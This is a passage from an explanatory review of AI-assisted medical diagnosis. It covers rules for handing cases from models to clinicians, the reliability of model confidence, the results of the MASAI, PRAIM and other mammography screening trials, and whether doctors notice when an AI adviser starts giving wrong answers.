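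### Results on mammograms and chest X-rays

Dvijotham and colleagues simulated CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Of these, 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two radiologists read each mammogram in England, and a third opinion can settle a disagreement. When CoDoC handed a case to the radiologists, the simulation used the decision they had recorded at the time. A second test used a diagnostic model from different developers and 7,074 exams from New York, where one radiologist reads each mammogram.

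| Place | Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Two radiologists, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| England | Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| England | CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| England | CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| New York | One radiologist | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| New York | Model alone | 86.7% | 70.0% |
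| New York | CoDoC | 96.7% | 90.9% |

The system was the first to beat double reading in a large British screening dataset. When set to produce fewer false alarms, it cut radiologists' work from 2.1 readings per woman to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in their table imply about 20%.

The New York model was worse than the radiologist in both sensitivity and specificity, but adding it still improved the result because the two made different mistakes. Radiologists there recalled many healthy women, and for some of those women the model's score was low enough to reliably rule out cancer. CoDoC would have cut recalls from 159 to 88 per 1,000 women. Its sensitivity is much less certain than its specificity because only about 30 women in the test had cancer.

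Dvijotham and colleagues write that CoDoC with a single radiologist, who read only 15% of the mammograms, was more accurate than the English double reading. This claim is harder to accept. CoDoC's specificity was slightly higher, at 96.5%, but its sensitivity was lower, at 64.4%, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. They counted a sensitivity up to five points lower as "non-inferior" in their statistical test, and a screening programme might not agree.

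The chest X-rays came from 23,954 people at three tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All of them had also had a laboratory test for the disease, and the X-ray reading was used to represent the decision on who needs that test. Radiologists and models from five companies had read the X-rays. For three of the models, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% without a significant loss of sensitivity, with a radiologist reading between a quarter and a third of the X-rays.

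CoDoC did not improve results for the other two models, which were the most accurate. Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether a better hand-over rule would have helped by training CoDoC on the same X-rays they tested it on and allowing it up to ten separate ranges of scores to hand over. Even with these advantages, it barely improved on the models alone, so no rule that relies on the score could have made the radiologists useful there. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before it pays anyone to review a model's doubtful ones.

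None of these simulations affected a patient, and Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the research as purely theoretical. Using old readings also assumes that radiologists would have read the scans the same way if a machine had handed them over.

### Selective prediction

The simplest rule is for the AI to hand over any scan on which its confidence falls below a threshold, as in Chow's reject option. Researchers now call this selective prediction. They measure its performance by coverage, which is the share of scans the AI keeps, and selective risk, which is the share of those scans it gets wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if confidence is a good guide to accuracy.

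In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule on 546 past emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. Their system, Decision2Care, works through a whole case rather than a single scan. It chooses an examination, blood test or scan, adds the result to the patient's record and chooses again until it settles on a diagnosis. At each step it assigns a probability to every option on a list instead of writing text, and it gives its final diagnosis with a level of confidence.

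With no threshold, the system diagnosed all 546 cases (100% coverage) and got 71 wrong, a risk of 13.0%. With a threshold of 0.70, it kept 269 cases, about half, and got 4 wrong, a risk of 1.5%. The other 277 cases would have gone to a clinician. The system had diagnosed 210 of these correctly and 67 incorrectly, so the clinician would review about three correct diagnoses for every wrong one.

These figures depend heavily on appendicitis. Decision2Care kept 130 of the 148 patients with that disease and got them all right. It kept only 35% of the other 398 patients, so a hospital that sees less appendicitis would save less work.

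Bao and colleagues did not measure clinicians' accuracy on the 277 cases. Decision2Care was right on 76% of them. In an earlier study, four physicians were right on 77.6% of a sample of 290 admissions, which were mostly of the same types but included easy cases. The comparison is rough, but the physicians may well have been no better than the system on the cases that were hard for it. The selective prediction rule cannot detect this because it contains no information about the person who receives the case.

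### Learning to defer

Learning to defer adds that information. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed methods that train the diagnostic model and the hand-over rule together, using cases for which a human answer is also on record. For each training case, let *m* be 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *h* be the same for the human. Let *r* be 1 if the rule hands the case over and 0 if the model keeps it. As before, *c*/*C* is the cost of a review as a share of the cost of an error. Training looks for the rule with the lowest average of

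**(1 − *r*)·*m* + *r*·(*h* + *c*/*C*)**

The two terms are the costs from the earlier rule, with recorded errors in place of estimated error rates. Computers cannot easily minimise a count of errors, because a small change to the rule usually leaves the count unchanged and so doesn't show which changes would reduce it. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, and try to prove that the rule that minimises it also has the lowest real cost.

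The two methods disagree on the three invented scans in the next table. Under selective prediction, the AI keeps every scan on which its confidence is above 90%. A review counts as 1% as bad as an error.

| Scan | Model's confidence | Model's true error rate | Clinician's error rate | Selective prediction | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint shadow that experts also dispute | 80% | 20% | 25% | Clinician | Model |
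| Old surgical scar that can resemble a tumour | 94% | 6% | 1% | Model | Clinician |
| Rare disease that resembles a common one | 97% | 30% | 5% | Model | Clinician |

The answer in the last row assumes that the rule can recognise this kind of scan, either from the image or from other facts about the patient. CoDoC is a simple form of learning to defer in which the diagnostic model stays fixed and the rule receives only that model's score, so the rule would treat a scan showing the rare disease like every other scan that scored 97%.

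Learning to defer also needs human readings of the training cases, and few public datasets have them. Researchers have usually simulated these readings by randomly flipping some of the correct answers. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, instead used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. They compared the usual system, which assigns each X-ray to the model or a radiologist, with one that can also assign it to a radiologist who sees the model's output. In the table, "best single reader" is whichever of these three is most accurate when it reads every X-ray.

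| X-ray dataset | Best single reader | Learning to defer | With the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR, real readings | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert, partly simulated | 91.0% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR, partly simulated | 94.0% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

Ordinary learning to defer improved accuracy on both partly simulated datasets but not on the real one. Sun and colleagues suspect that 324 X-rays were too few to train the deferral rule. Another possibility is that simulated errors follow more regular patterns than real ones, in which case earlier studies overstated the benefit.

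The third option helped a great deal, and the radiologist received 38% of the cases. However, the rule behind that 97.5% was fairly crude. A version that was given only the name of the condition, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, did just as well. That version must make the same choice for every patient being checked for the same condition, so it amounts to a list of who reads each of 14 conditions best. Such a list could still be useful to a hospital, and it would be easy to check. Because no radiologist had read every X-ray, Sun and colleagues pooled up to ten radiologists into one average reader, and a real radiologist may have different strengths. CoDoC did reasonably well on this point. In the English data, it improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every radiologist whose readings were not used to train it.

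### When confidence is a poor guide

Selective prediction fails if a model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a test of eight vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They showed each model 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans and asked whether the slice showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident it was from 0 to 100. Stated confidence is an attractive signal for deciding when to hand over a scan because any chatbot will provide it on request.

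Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested eight models on scan slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour. Even though they picked the thresholds after seeing the correct answers, no threshold brought any model's error rate down to 5% on the slices it kept. When they allowed 10% errors, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%. All eight models are openly available and fairly small, so stronger commercial ones may do better.

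The confidence mostly reflected which answer the model gave. Gemma-4-12B averaged 97% confidence when it reported a tumour and 90.5% when it did not, and for each answer the figure was almost the same whether that answer was right or wrong. Recalibrating the numbers, for example by shrinking them all towards 50%, would not help, because a threshold depends on how the cases are ranked and this kind of recalibration leaves the ranking unchanged.

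The models' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they would miss small tumours. On the smallest lesions, sensitivity ranged from 3% to 46% depending on the model, and for most models it rose steeply with lesion size, but average confidence hardly changed. A clinic that used confidence to decide which slices need a radiologist would send too few of the slices most likely to contain a missed tumour.

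The way developers train chatbots may be part of the reason. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, point to evidence that training on instructions and human preferences makes models more accurate but inflates their confidence. They trained two versions of a medical model on the same images. One writes its answer as text, and the other gives a probability to each option on a list, as Decision2Care does. The second version was about as accurate on most tasks, and its confidence matched its accuracy much better, with up to ten times less calibration error. Tang and Chen caution that the second version also received more detailed training signals, so the list of options may not explain all of the improvement.

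A model can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for rare diseases. Suppose it reports 95% confidence on each of 1,000 scans and gets 950 right, which is perfect calibration. If 980 of the patients have common conditions and the model is right on 945 of them, it is wrong on 15 of the 20 with a rare disease. A system that refers only scans below 90% confidence would send none of those 20 to a doctor.

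Hospitals will find it hard to check whether a system's confidence is low enough when it misdiagnoses a rare disease, because they have few cases to test. The 546 admissions in the Decision2Care test included only 7 patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and the system diagnosed 3 of them correctly. Seven patients are too few to show whether its confidence was low enough on the other four. Larger groups are easier to study. The English mammography model raised more false alarms than radiologists did in women over 70, and CoDoC handed over more of those women's scans, although it had no information about age. That recovered much of the lost specificity but did not bring it up to the radiologists' level.

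### Moving to a new population

As with IDx-DR's referrals, positive answers are less reliable where the disease is rarer, so a confidence threshold that works in one clinic can fail in another even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the brain MRI test, 70% of the glioma patients' slices showed a lesion or other treated area, and 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "tumour" answers were wrong. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues calculated that if only 10% of the slices had shown one, 81% of those answers would have been wrong. The model is also most confident in its "tumour" answers, so a high threshold would have left the false alarms with the model and sent the more reliable "no tumour" answers to a doctor.

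Testing on healthy people, by contrast, can make a model look safer than it is, because a model that rarely reports tumours will make few errors where there are few tumours to find. The model InternVL2.5-8B was wrong on less than 5% of slices from healthy volunteers and would have met a strict safety target on them without handing any to a clinician. But it missed 58% of the abnormal slices from glioma patients.

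Dvijotham and colleagues tested the mammography model at an American community screening centre whose patients it had not trained on. On its own, the model was less accurate there. They then retrained only CoDoC, using 8,783 local exams that included 139 cancers. The combination's sensitivity was 6.9 percentage points higher than that of the centre's radiologists, at a similar specificity, and it needed 55% fewer human readings. Retraining the hand-over rule takes much less work than retraining a diagnostic model, but the hospital must first collect local cases with known outcomes, and it will probably have to repeat the process when its scanners or patients change.

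### Confident errors

Even with a good threshold, nobody reviews the errors a system makes when its confidence is above it. Bao and colleagues examined the four such errors that Decision2Care made. All four patients had disease of the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas, and in each case the system's confidence jumped from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85 after a single imaging report. When the researchers removed that report and repeated the diagnosis, the system got three of the four right.

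In the remaining case, a gallstone had inflamed the patient's pancreas, but the system diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder. It had never ordered the blood test for pancreatic enzymes. Adding the result did not change the diagnosis but lowered the confidence to 0.62, so the case would have gone to a clinician. One of the other three errors is debatable, because the system diagnosed internal bleeding that the scan did show. The scan was from the day after an operation to remove the gallbladder, and the hospital had recorded the gallbladder disease that led to the operation.

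Decision2Care handled missing evidence better than misleading evidence. When Bao and colleagues withheld the patients' histories, its overall accuracy fell from 86.5% to 59.4%, but it handed more cases to clinicians and was still right on 97.5% of those it kept. When they replaced the decisive test results with normal ones, it kept only 4.2% of cases and was wrong on about one in six of them. A false but convincing result can therefore raise both the system's error rate and its confidence.

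The researchers found these errors because they knew the right answers. A hospital would have to look for them, for instance by having clinicians check a random sample of the cases the model kept. Checking 50 of the 269 cases would find, on average, fewer than one of the four errors, so such audits have to be large or run for a long time.

### What a hand-over does to the clinician

Simulations like CoDoC's assume that a clinician who receives a case from an AI makes the same decision she would have made without the AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. They recruited 259 clinicians, mostly hospital doctors, in nine US states and gave each of them nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. For each patient, the clinician judged which, if any, of pneumonia,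 heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were contributing, and chose treatments.

The clinicians worked through the first three cases without AI. For the other six, one randomly chosen group saw all the model's predictions, including some that were badly wrong. For the second group, the researchers hid the badly wrong predictions and displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. These clinicians first had to answer a question to show they understood that the model might or might not favour the diagnosis and that they should judge for themselves.

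The table covers only the judgements for which the model's prediction was poor enough to hide.

| Outcome | Without AI | Told that the model deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 64% |
| Diseases missed, of those present | 39% | 46% |
| Diseases wrongly diagnosed, of those absent | 27% | 21% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 41% |

Overall diagnostic accuracy was almost the same, but the clinicians missed more diagnoses and treatments. Measuring accuracy alone would have made handing over seem harmless. The rise in missed treatments is statistically significant, but the rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance.

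The cases without AI always came first, which weakens this comparison because tiredness or boredom may have made the clinicians less thorough later on. Comparing the two randomised groups is fairer, but the result is not much more reassuring. Clinicians who saw the model's wrong predictions missed 41% of needed treatments, against 42% for those told that it had deferred. Hiding the wrong predictions prevented many false diagnoses and unneeded treatments but did not reduce missed treatments.

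Jabbour and colleagues offer several explanations. When the model gave no prediction for a disease, some clinicians may have assumed the disease was absent, despite the question they had answered. Others may have focused on the diseases for which the model gave a prediction, since those were on the screen. The clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, and some research links slower, more deliberate reasoning to more diagnostic errors. The study can't separate these explanations, and the remedy depends on which is right. If clinicians take a missing prediction to mean that the disease is absent, better wording or training might be enough. If the visible predictions draw attention away from the other diseases, the system may have to hide all its predictions whenever it hides one.

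CoDoC hands over whole scans and shows the clinician no predictions, so the second explanation would not apply to it. The first might, because a radiologist who receives only scans the model was unsure about knows that the model was not sure of cancer. A hospital could weaken that signal by mixing in some scans on which the model was confident. Radiologists would have more scans to read, but the extra readings would also check the model's accuracy on cases normally left to it.

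The result also affects how developers should train these systems. In the learning-to-defer formula, *h* comes from old records, made by clinicians who had no machine handing them cases. If a hand-over makes clinicians miss more disease, the records understate *h*, and the rule will send clinicians some cases that the model would have handled better. Developers can correct this only by collecting new readings from clinicians who know that the model has deferred.

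## Sorting mammograms for one or two radiologists in Sweden

CoDoC's results on mammograms came from old records. In April 2021, researchers in southern Sweden began testing a related idea on women as they came for screening. In their trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, but every result still needed a radiologist's decision.

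European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. A programme therefore needs about 2,300 second readings to find one more cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Ordinary screening in this part of Sweden finds cancer in about 5 women in 1,000, so most second readings are of women without cancer. An AI that identifies mammograms likely to show cancer would let a programme reserve second readings for those.

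### How the trial worked

Suppose a 52-year-old woman has a routine mammogram in Malmö. The hospital's image system then randomly assigns her to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read her mammogram without AI, and the second knows what the first decided. In the AI group, a program called Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scores the mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads it if it scores 1 to 9, and two read it if it scores 10. In both groups, a radiologist who is unsure can send the case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests.

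Transpara also marks suspicious areas on mammograms that score 8 or higher. Radiologists were instructed to read the images first and switch on the marks at the end, but the score was on the screen from the start. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest scores, they were to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms if they knew a mammogram was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew it was high-risk. Most designers try to keep a machine's output from swaying the reader, but Lång and colleagues tried to use that influence. The danger is that a radiologist may skim a low-scoring mammogram that does show a cancer.

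By December 2022 the researchers had randomised 105,934 women. Only 172 of the women who came for screening had opted out, so the participants were close to the programme's usual population. After 19 exclusions, the analysis covered 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group. The same 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the results.

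### Readings saved

The interim report covers the first 80,020 women, and its counts show where the reduction in readings came from. The table shows how the readings in the AI group add up.

| AI group, interim analysis | Number | Readings each | Total readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms scoring 1–9 | 36,815 | 1 | 36,815 |
| Mammograms scoring 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 5,750 |
| Mammograms with no score because the software failed | 306 | 2 | 612 |
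| Consensus meetings | 1,584 | 2 | 3,168 |
| All | | | 46,345 |

Radiologists did an average of 1.16 readings per woman for the 39,996 women in the AI group. They did 83,231 readings for the 40,024 women in the control group, or 2.08 per woman, so the AI group required 44.3% fewer readings. In the full trial, the reduction was 44.2%.

Because a radiologist still reads every image, this design can never save much more than about 44% of the reading workload. Dropping the second reading for everyone, with the same number of consensus meetings, would have saved 48%. Having two radiologists read the highest-risk mammograms therefore reduced the saving by only about four percentage points.

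Lång and colleagues did not measure working time. They estimate that one radiologist reading 50 mammograms an hour would have finished the AI group's readings 4.6 months sooner than the control group's. Working time probably fell by less than the number of readings did, because the readings avoided were mostly of easy images.

Most of the cancers were in the small group that had two readers.

| AI score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
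|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 72.3 |

A second reading takes a radiologist's time whatever the score, but radiologists found cancer about 370 times as often at a score of 10 as at scores of 1 to 7. When every mammogram is read twice, radiologists spend most of their time on mammograms that almost never show cancer.

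### Cancers found at screening

The researchers would have considered stopping the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. At the interim analysis, the rate was 6.1, against 5.1 in the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. For the full trial, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that 338 cancers were detected in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, a 29% increase (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists recalled 83 more women in the AI group and found 76 more cancers, so there were only seven more false alarms.

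Finding more cancers can also cause harm, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have affected the woman's health. Detecting one of these, which doctors call overdiagnosis, exposes her to unnecessary treatment. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues point out that none of the additional ductal cancers in situ, the main type, was low-grade, the kind least likely to become dangerous. The other 53 cancers were invasive, and the increase was mainly in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

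The extra invasive cancers, however, included both slow-growing and aggressive types. The largest increase was in grade I tumours, the slowest-growing kind, with 100 in the AI group and 67 in the control group. The AI group also had more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type (16 against 6), so the extra cancers were not all harmless. The number of cancers found at screening does not show how many women benefited.

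### Why interval cancers matter more

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that is diagnosed before the next screening is due. The MASAI trial also counted cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening as interval cancers. Interval cancers usually have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. In earlier studies, 20–30% of them had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, so a better reading might have caught them.

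If AI helps radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should turn up as interval cancers, but if it mostly finds harmless ones, detection will rise without reducing interval cancers. Lång and colleagues note that tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, finds more cancers than ordinary mammography but has not convincingly reduced interval cancers. They therefore made the interval cancer rate the trial's main outcome, although this meant waiting at least two years after the last woman was screened.

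Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the result in *The Lancet* in January.

| Outcome | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it aimed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20. The top of the confidence interval is just below that, so the trial met its target.

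The result rules out an increase of 20% or more in the interval cancer rate, at the usual level of confidence, but not a smaller increase. Among 100,000 women screened in the ordinary way, about 176 would have an interval cancer. With AI, the confidence interval runs from about 62 fewer to about 32 more. Because that range includes both a decrease and an increase, the result does not show that AI lowers the rate. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about four times in ten.

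Many press reports mistakenly presented the 12% fall in interval cancers as something the AI caused. Examples are ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which draws on the journal's own press material, and the headline of The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. The 12% is the trial's best single estimate, but it rests on a difference of 11 women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from July 2026, correctly calls the fall nonsignificant.

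The same caution applies to the reported 27% fall in interval cancers of aggressive subtypes, from 59 to 43. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. A standard calculation from the counts gives a range from about 51% fewer such cancers to 8% more.

The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant, but overdiagnosis could account for part of it. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, which is 338 out of 420 (80.5%) in the AI group and 262 out of 355 (73.8%) in the control group. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the additional cancers found at screening, which may include overdiagnosed ones.

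Randomisation should also give the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of that difference may be chance. If the rest are dangerous cancers that radiologists found early, the next screening round should find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the control group. If the gap never closes, overdiagnosis is the likelier explanation. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that Lång says the team plans to study the next round. The article's headline gets the result backwards, since screening by definition does not find interval cancers.

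### Sorting and marking

MASAI tested AI both for sorting mammograms to be read by one or two radiologists and for marking where they should look. For every woman in the AI group, the trial combined sorting, marking and an AI score on the radiologist's screen, so it could not measure how much each part contributed.

Sorting clearly accounts for the saved readings. The additional cancers more likely come from the marks and the visible score, because removing a second reader should, if anything, lower detection. A hospital that adopted only the sorting to save money might therefore reduce its workload without getting the 29% increase in cancers detected.

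The researchers can partly separate the two by running Transpara on the control group's mammograms, which Lång says they are doing. In both groups, two radiologists read every mammogram that scored 10. If the AI group's readers found more cancers among those, the marks or the score must have helped, because the number of readers was the same. Mammograms that scored below 8 had no marks, so a difference among them would reflect the missing second reader and the effect of seeing a low score.

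Radiologists in the trial were instructed to recall nearly all women in the AI's top 1%, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Following the instruction would have led to many more false alarms. This result comes from experienced readers who knew they were in a trial. In other experiments, wrong AI scores misled radiologists, and Lång and colleagues warn that readers may rely on the AI too much as they get used to it.

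MASAI also used one hospital's radiologists, one type of mammography machine and one version of one program. In routine screening, Denmark's Capital Region has used AI since November 2021 to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection there rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the number of readings fell by a third. These figures compare the years before and after the change, so other improvements in the programme may have contributed.

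### Germany's PRAIM study

The largest study of AI in live mammography screening still had two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The study, called PRAIM, used software from the company Vara, which had staff on the research team.

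The software tags more than half of mammograms as normal. It can also raise an alert, which Eisemann and colleagues call a safety net, on about 1.5% of them. The alert appears only after the radiologist has judged the mammogram unsuspicious, and it marks an area for her to check again. She therefore forms her own opinion before seeing an alert, but she sees the "normal" tags before she starts.

In PRAIM, radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software or an ordinary viewer, so women were not assigned at random. A mammogram counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the AI. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for mammograms tagged normal, then switched to the ordinary viewer for the harder ones, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. This shifted easier cases into the AI group and left more of the cancers in the control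 group.

Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to have ended up in either group, judging by who the readers were and how the AI had tagged the images. Before the correction, detection was about 8% higher in the AI group, and recalls were also higher, at 44.5 per 1,000 women against 38.4. After it, detection was 17.6% higher (6.7 against 5.7 per 1,000), and recalls were slightly lower. The direction of the correction makes sense, and several checks supported it, but more than half of the 17.6% increase depends on a statistical model, while MASAI's 29% does not depend on one.

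PRAIM better shows the effect of marking alone. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the software's 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of those in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other reader might have caught some. They don't yet know how many of the rejected alerts also marked cancers.

Overdiagnosis is a bigger worry here than in MASAI. After the correction, ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for about 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. Interval cancers will again be the better test, but the 2025 report came too early to include them.

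### Leaving the lowest-risk mammograms to AI

In MASAI's interim analysis, radiologists found six cancers in 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. Some researchers propose letting AI clear such mammograms without a radiologist. The AI would then be fully autonomous for the women it cleared, whereas in MASAI one radiologist, instead of two, still read each of these mammograms.

The case for letting AI clear low-score mammograms on its own is largely that radiologists' time would do more good elsewhere. If one reading costs $5, each of the six cancers that radiologists found among these mammograms cost about $25,000 in readings, compared with about $11,000 for a cancer that a second reader finds in ordinary double reading. The radiologists also recalled 253 women with low scores who did not have cancer, about 41% of all the false alarms in the AI group. If AI had cleared all the low-score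 mammograms, total readings would have fallen by about 81% compared with double reading, rather than 44%.

PRAIM's data also suggest that a programme could, in principle, drop more than half of its readings and still find more cancers than it does now. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal, readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. This is because the safety net would have found more additional cancers than the skipped readings would have missed.

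A Spanish team tested the idea prospectively in Córdoba in the AITIC trial, which included 31,301 women. *Nature Medicine* published the results in March 2026. Under the AI strategy, nobody would read the low-risk mammograms, and two radiologists with AI support would read the rest. This cut the workload by 63.6%, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography*. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Since a mammogram nobody reads cannot lead to a recall, the additional recalls must have come from the ones radiologists read with the AI's help.

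Every mammogram in AITIC also went through standard double reading, however, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, so the trial measured AI-only clearing without any woman depending on it. Norwegian researchers have done similar work on past examinations. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that AI triage could have cut human readings of those examinations by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

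The small number of cancers found among low-risk mammograms may be an undercount, because radiologists who saw the AI's rating may have looked less carefully. In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. Chance and the radiologists' choice of viewer could also explain the difference. If the control group's rate is more accurate, automatically clearing the AI group's normal mammograms would have missed about 36 cancers rather than 20.

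Radiologists also use information that isn't in the image. In MASAI's interim analysis, they recalled 440 women despite a score of 1 to 9, 114 of them because of a symptom the woman had reported, such as a lump. A programme that let AI clear mammograms would need another way to identify these women, such as having a radiologist read the mammogram of every woman who reports a symptom.

If no radiologist read the low-scoring mammograms, mistakes would also take longer to discover. When a radiologist reads every image, a run of cancers with low scores shows up within weeks. Without that reading, the first sign may be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later, after a software update or a new mammography machine has already affected thousands of women. Radiologists could check a random sample, but at 0.2 cancers per 1,000 they would have to read about 5,000 mammograms to find one cancer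 on average.

These objections are stronger against ending human reading at once than against a trial in which women know that AI alone may clear them. MASAI's interval cancer result cannot replace such a trial, because a radiologist read every mammogram behind it. Gommers told reporters that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

Britain is testing the more cautious designs in its EDITH trial. The trial launched on 23 November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025) describes three groups. The first gets ordinary double reading. In the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI sorts mammograms for one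 or two readers, much as in MASAI. Mammograms in this group with a very high score always go to arbitration, where a further expert or a panel decides.

EDITH will test whether the Swedish results hold for other AI products and at about 30 screening centres. It will not directly test letting AI clear mammograms alone either, because at least one person will read every image in all three groups. The researchers will count interval cancers over three years, the usual gap between screenings in Britain. The gap in Sweden is 18 months to two years, so a cancer that a single reader misses in Britain has at least a year longer to grow before the next mammogram.

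## Whether doctors notice when the AI is wrong

Having a radiologist read every mammogram protects women from a bad AI score only if the radiologist can tell that it is bad. Researchers usually study this by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which the AI started out reliable and then broke down, and most participants did not notice.

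### Forty heart sounds

Forty-eight doctors and final-year medical students each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, for instance because of a murmur. A screen showed two graphs of the sound and the AI's answer. Schlicker and colleagues told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the graphs also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something was broken.

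Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened, gave an answer, rated their confidence, and then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Psychologists call the second procedure cognitive forcing, and researchers have proposed it as a defence against automation bias.

Average accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. In the first block, anyone who copied the AI would have scored 90%. In the other three blocks, participants beat the AI, so they must have overridden some of its errors. But they did worse than the think-first group had done before seeing the AI's answers. That group's unaided accuracy did not fall significantly from block to block, so harder recordings can't explain the decline.

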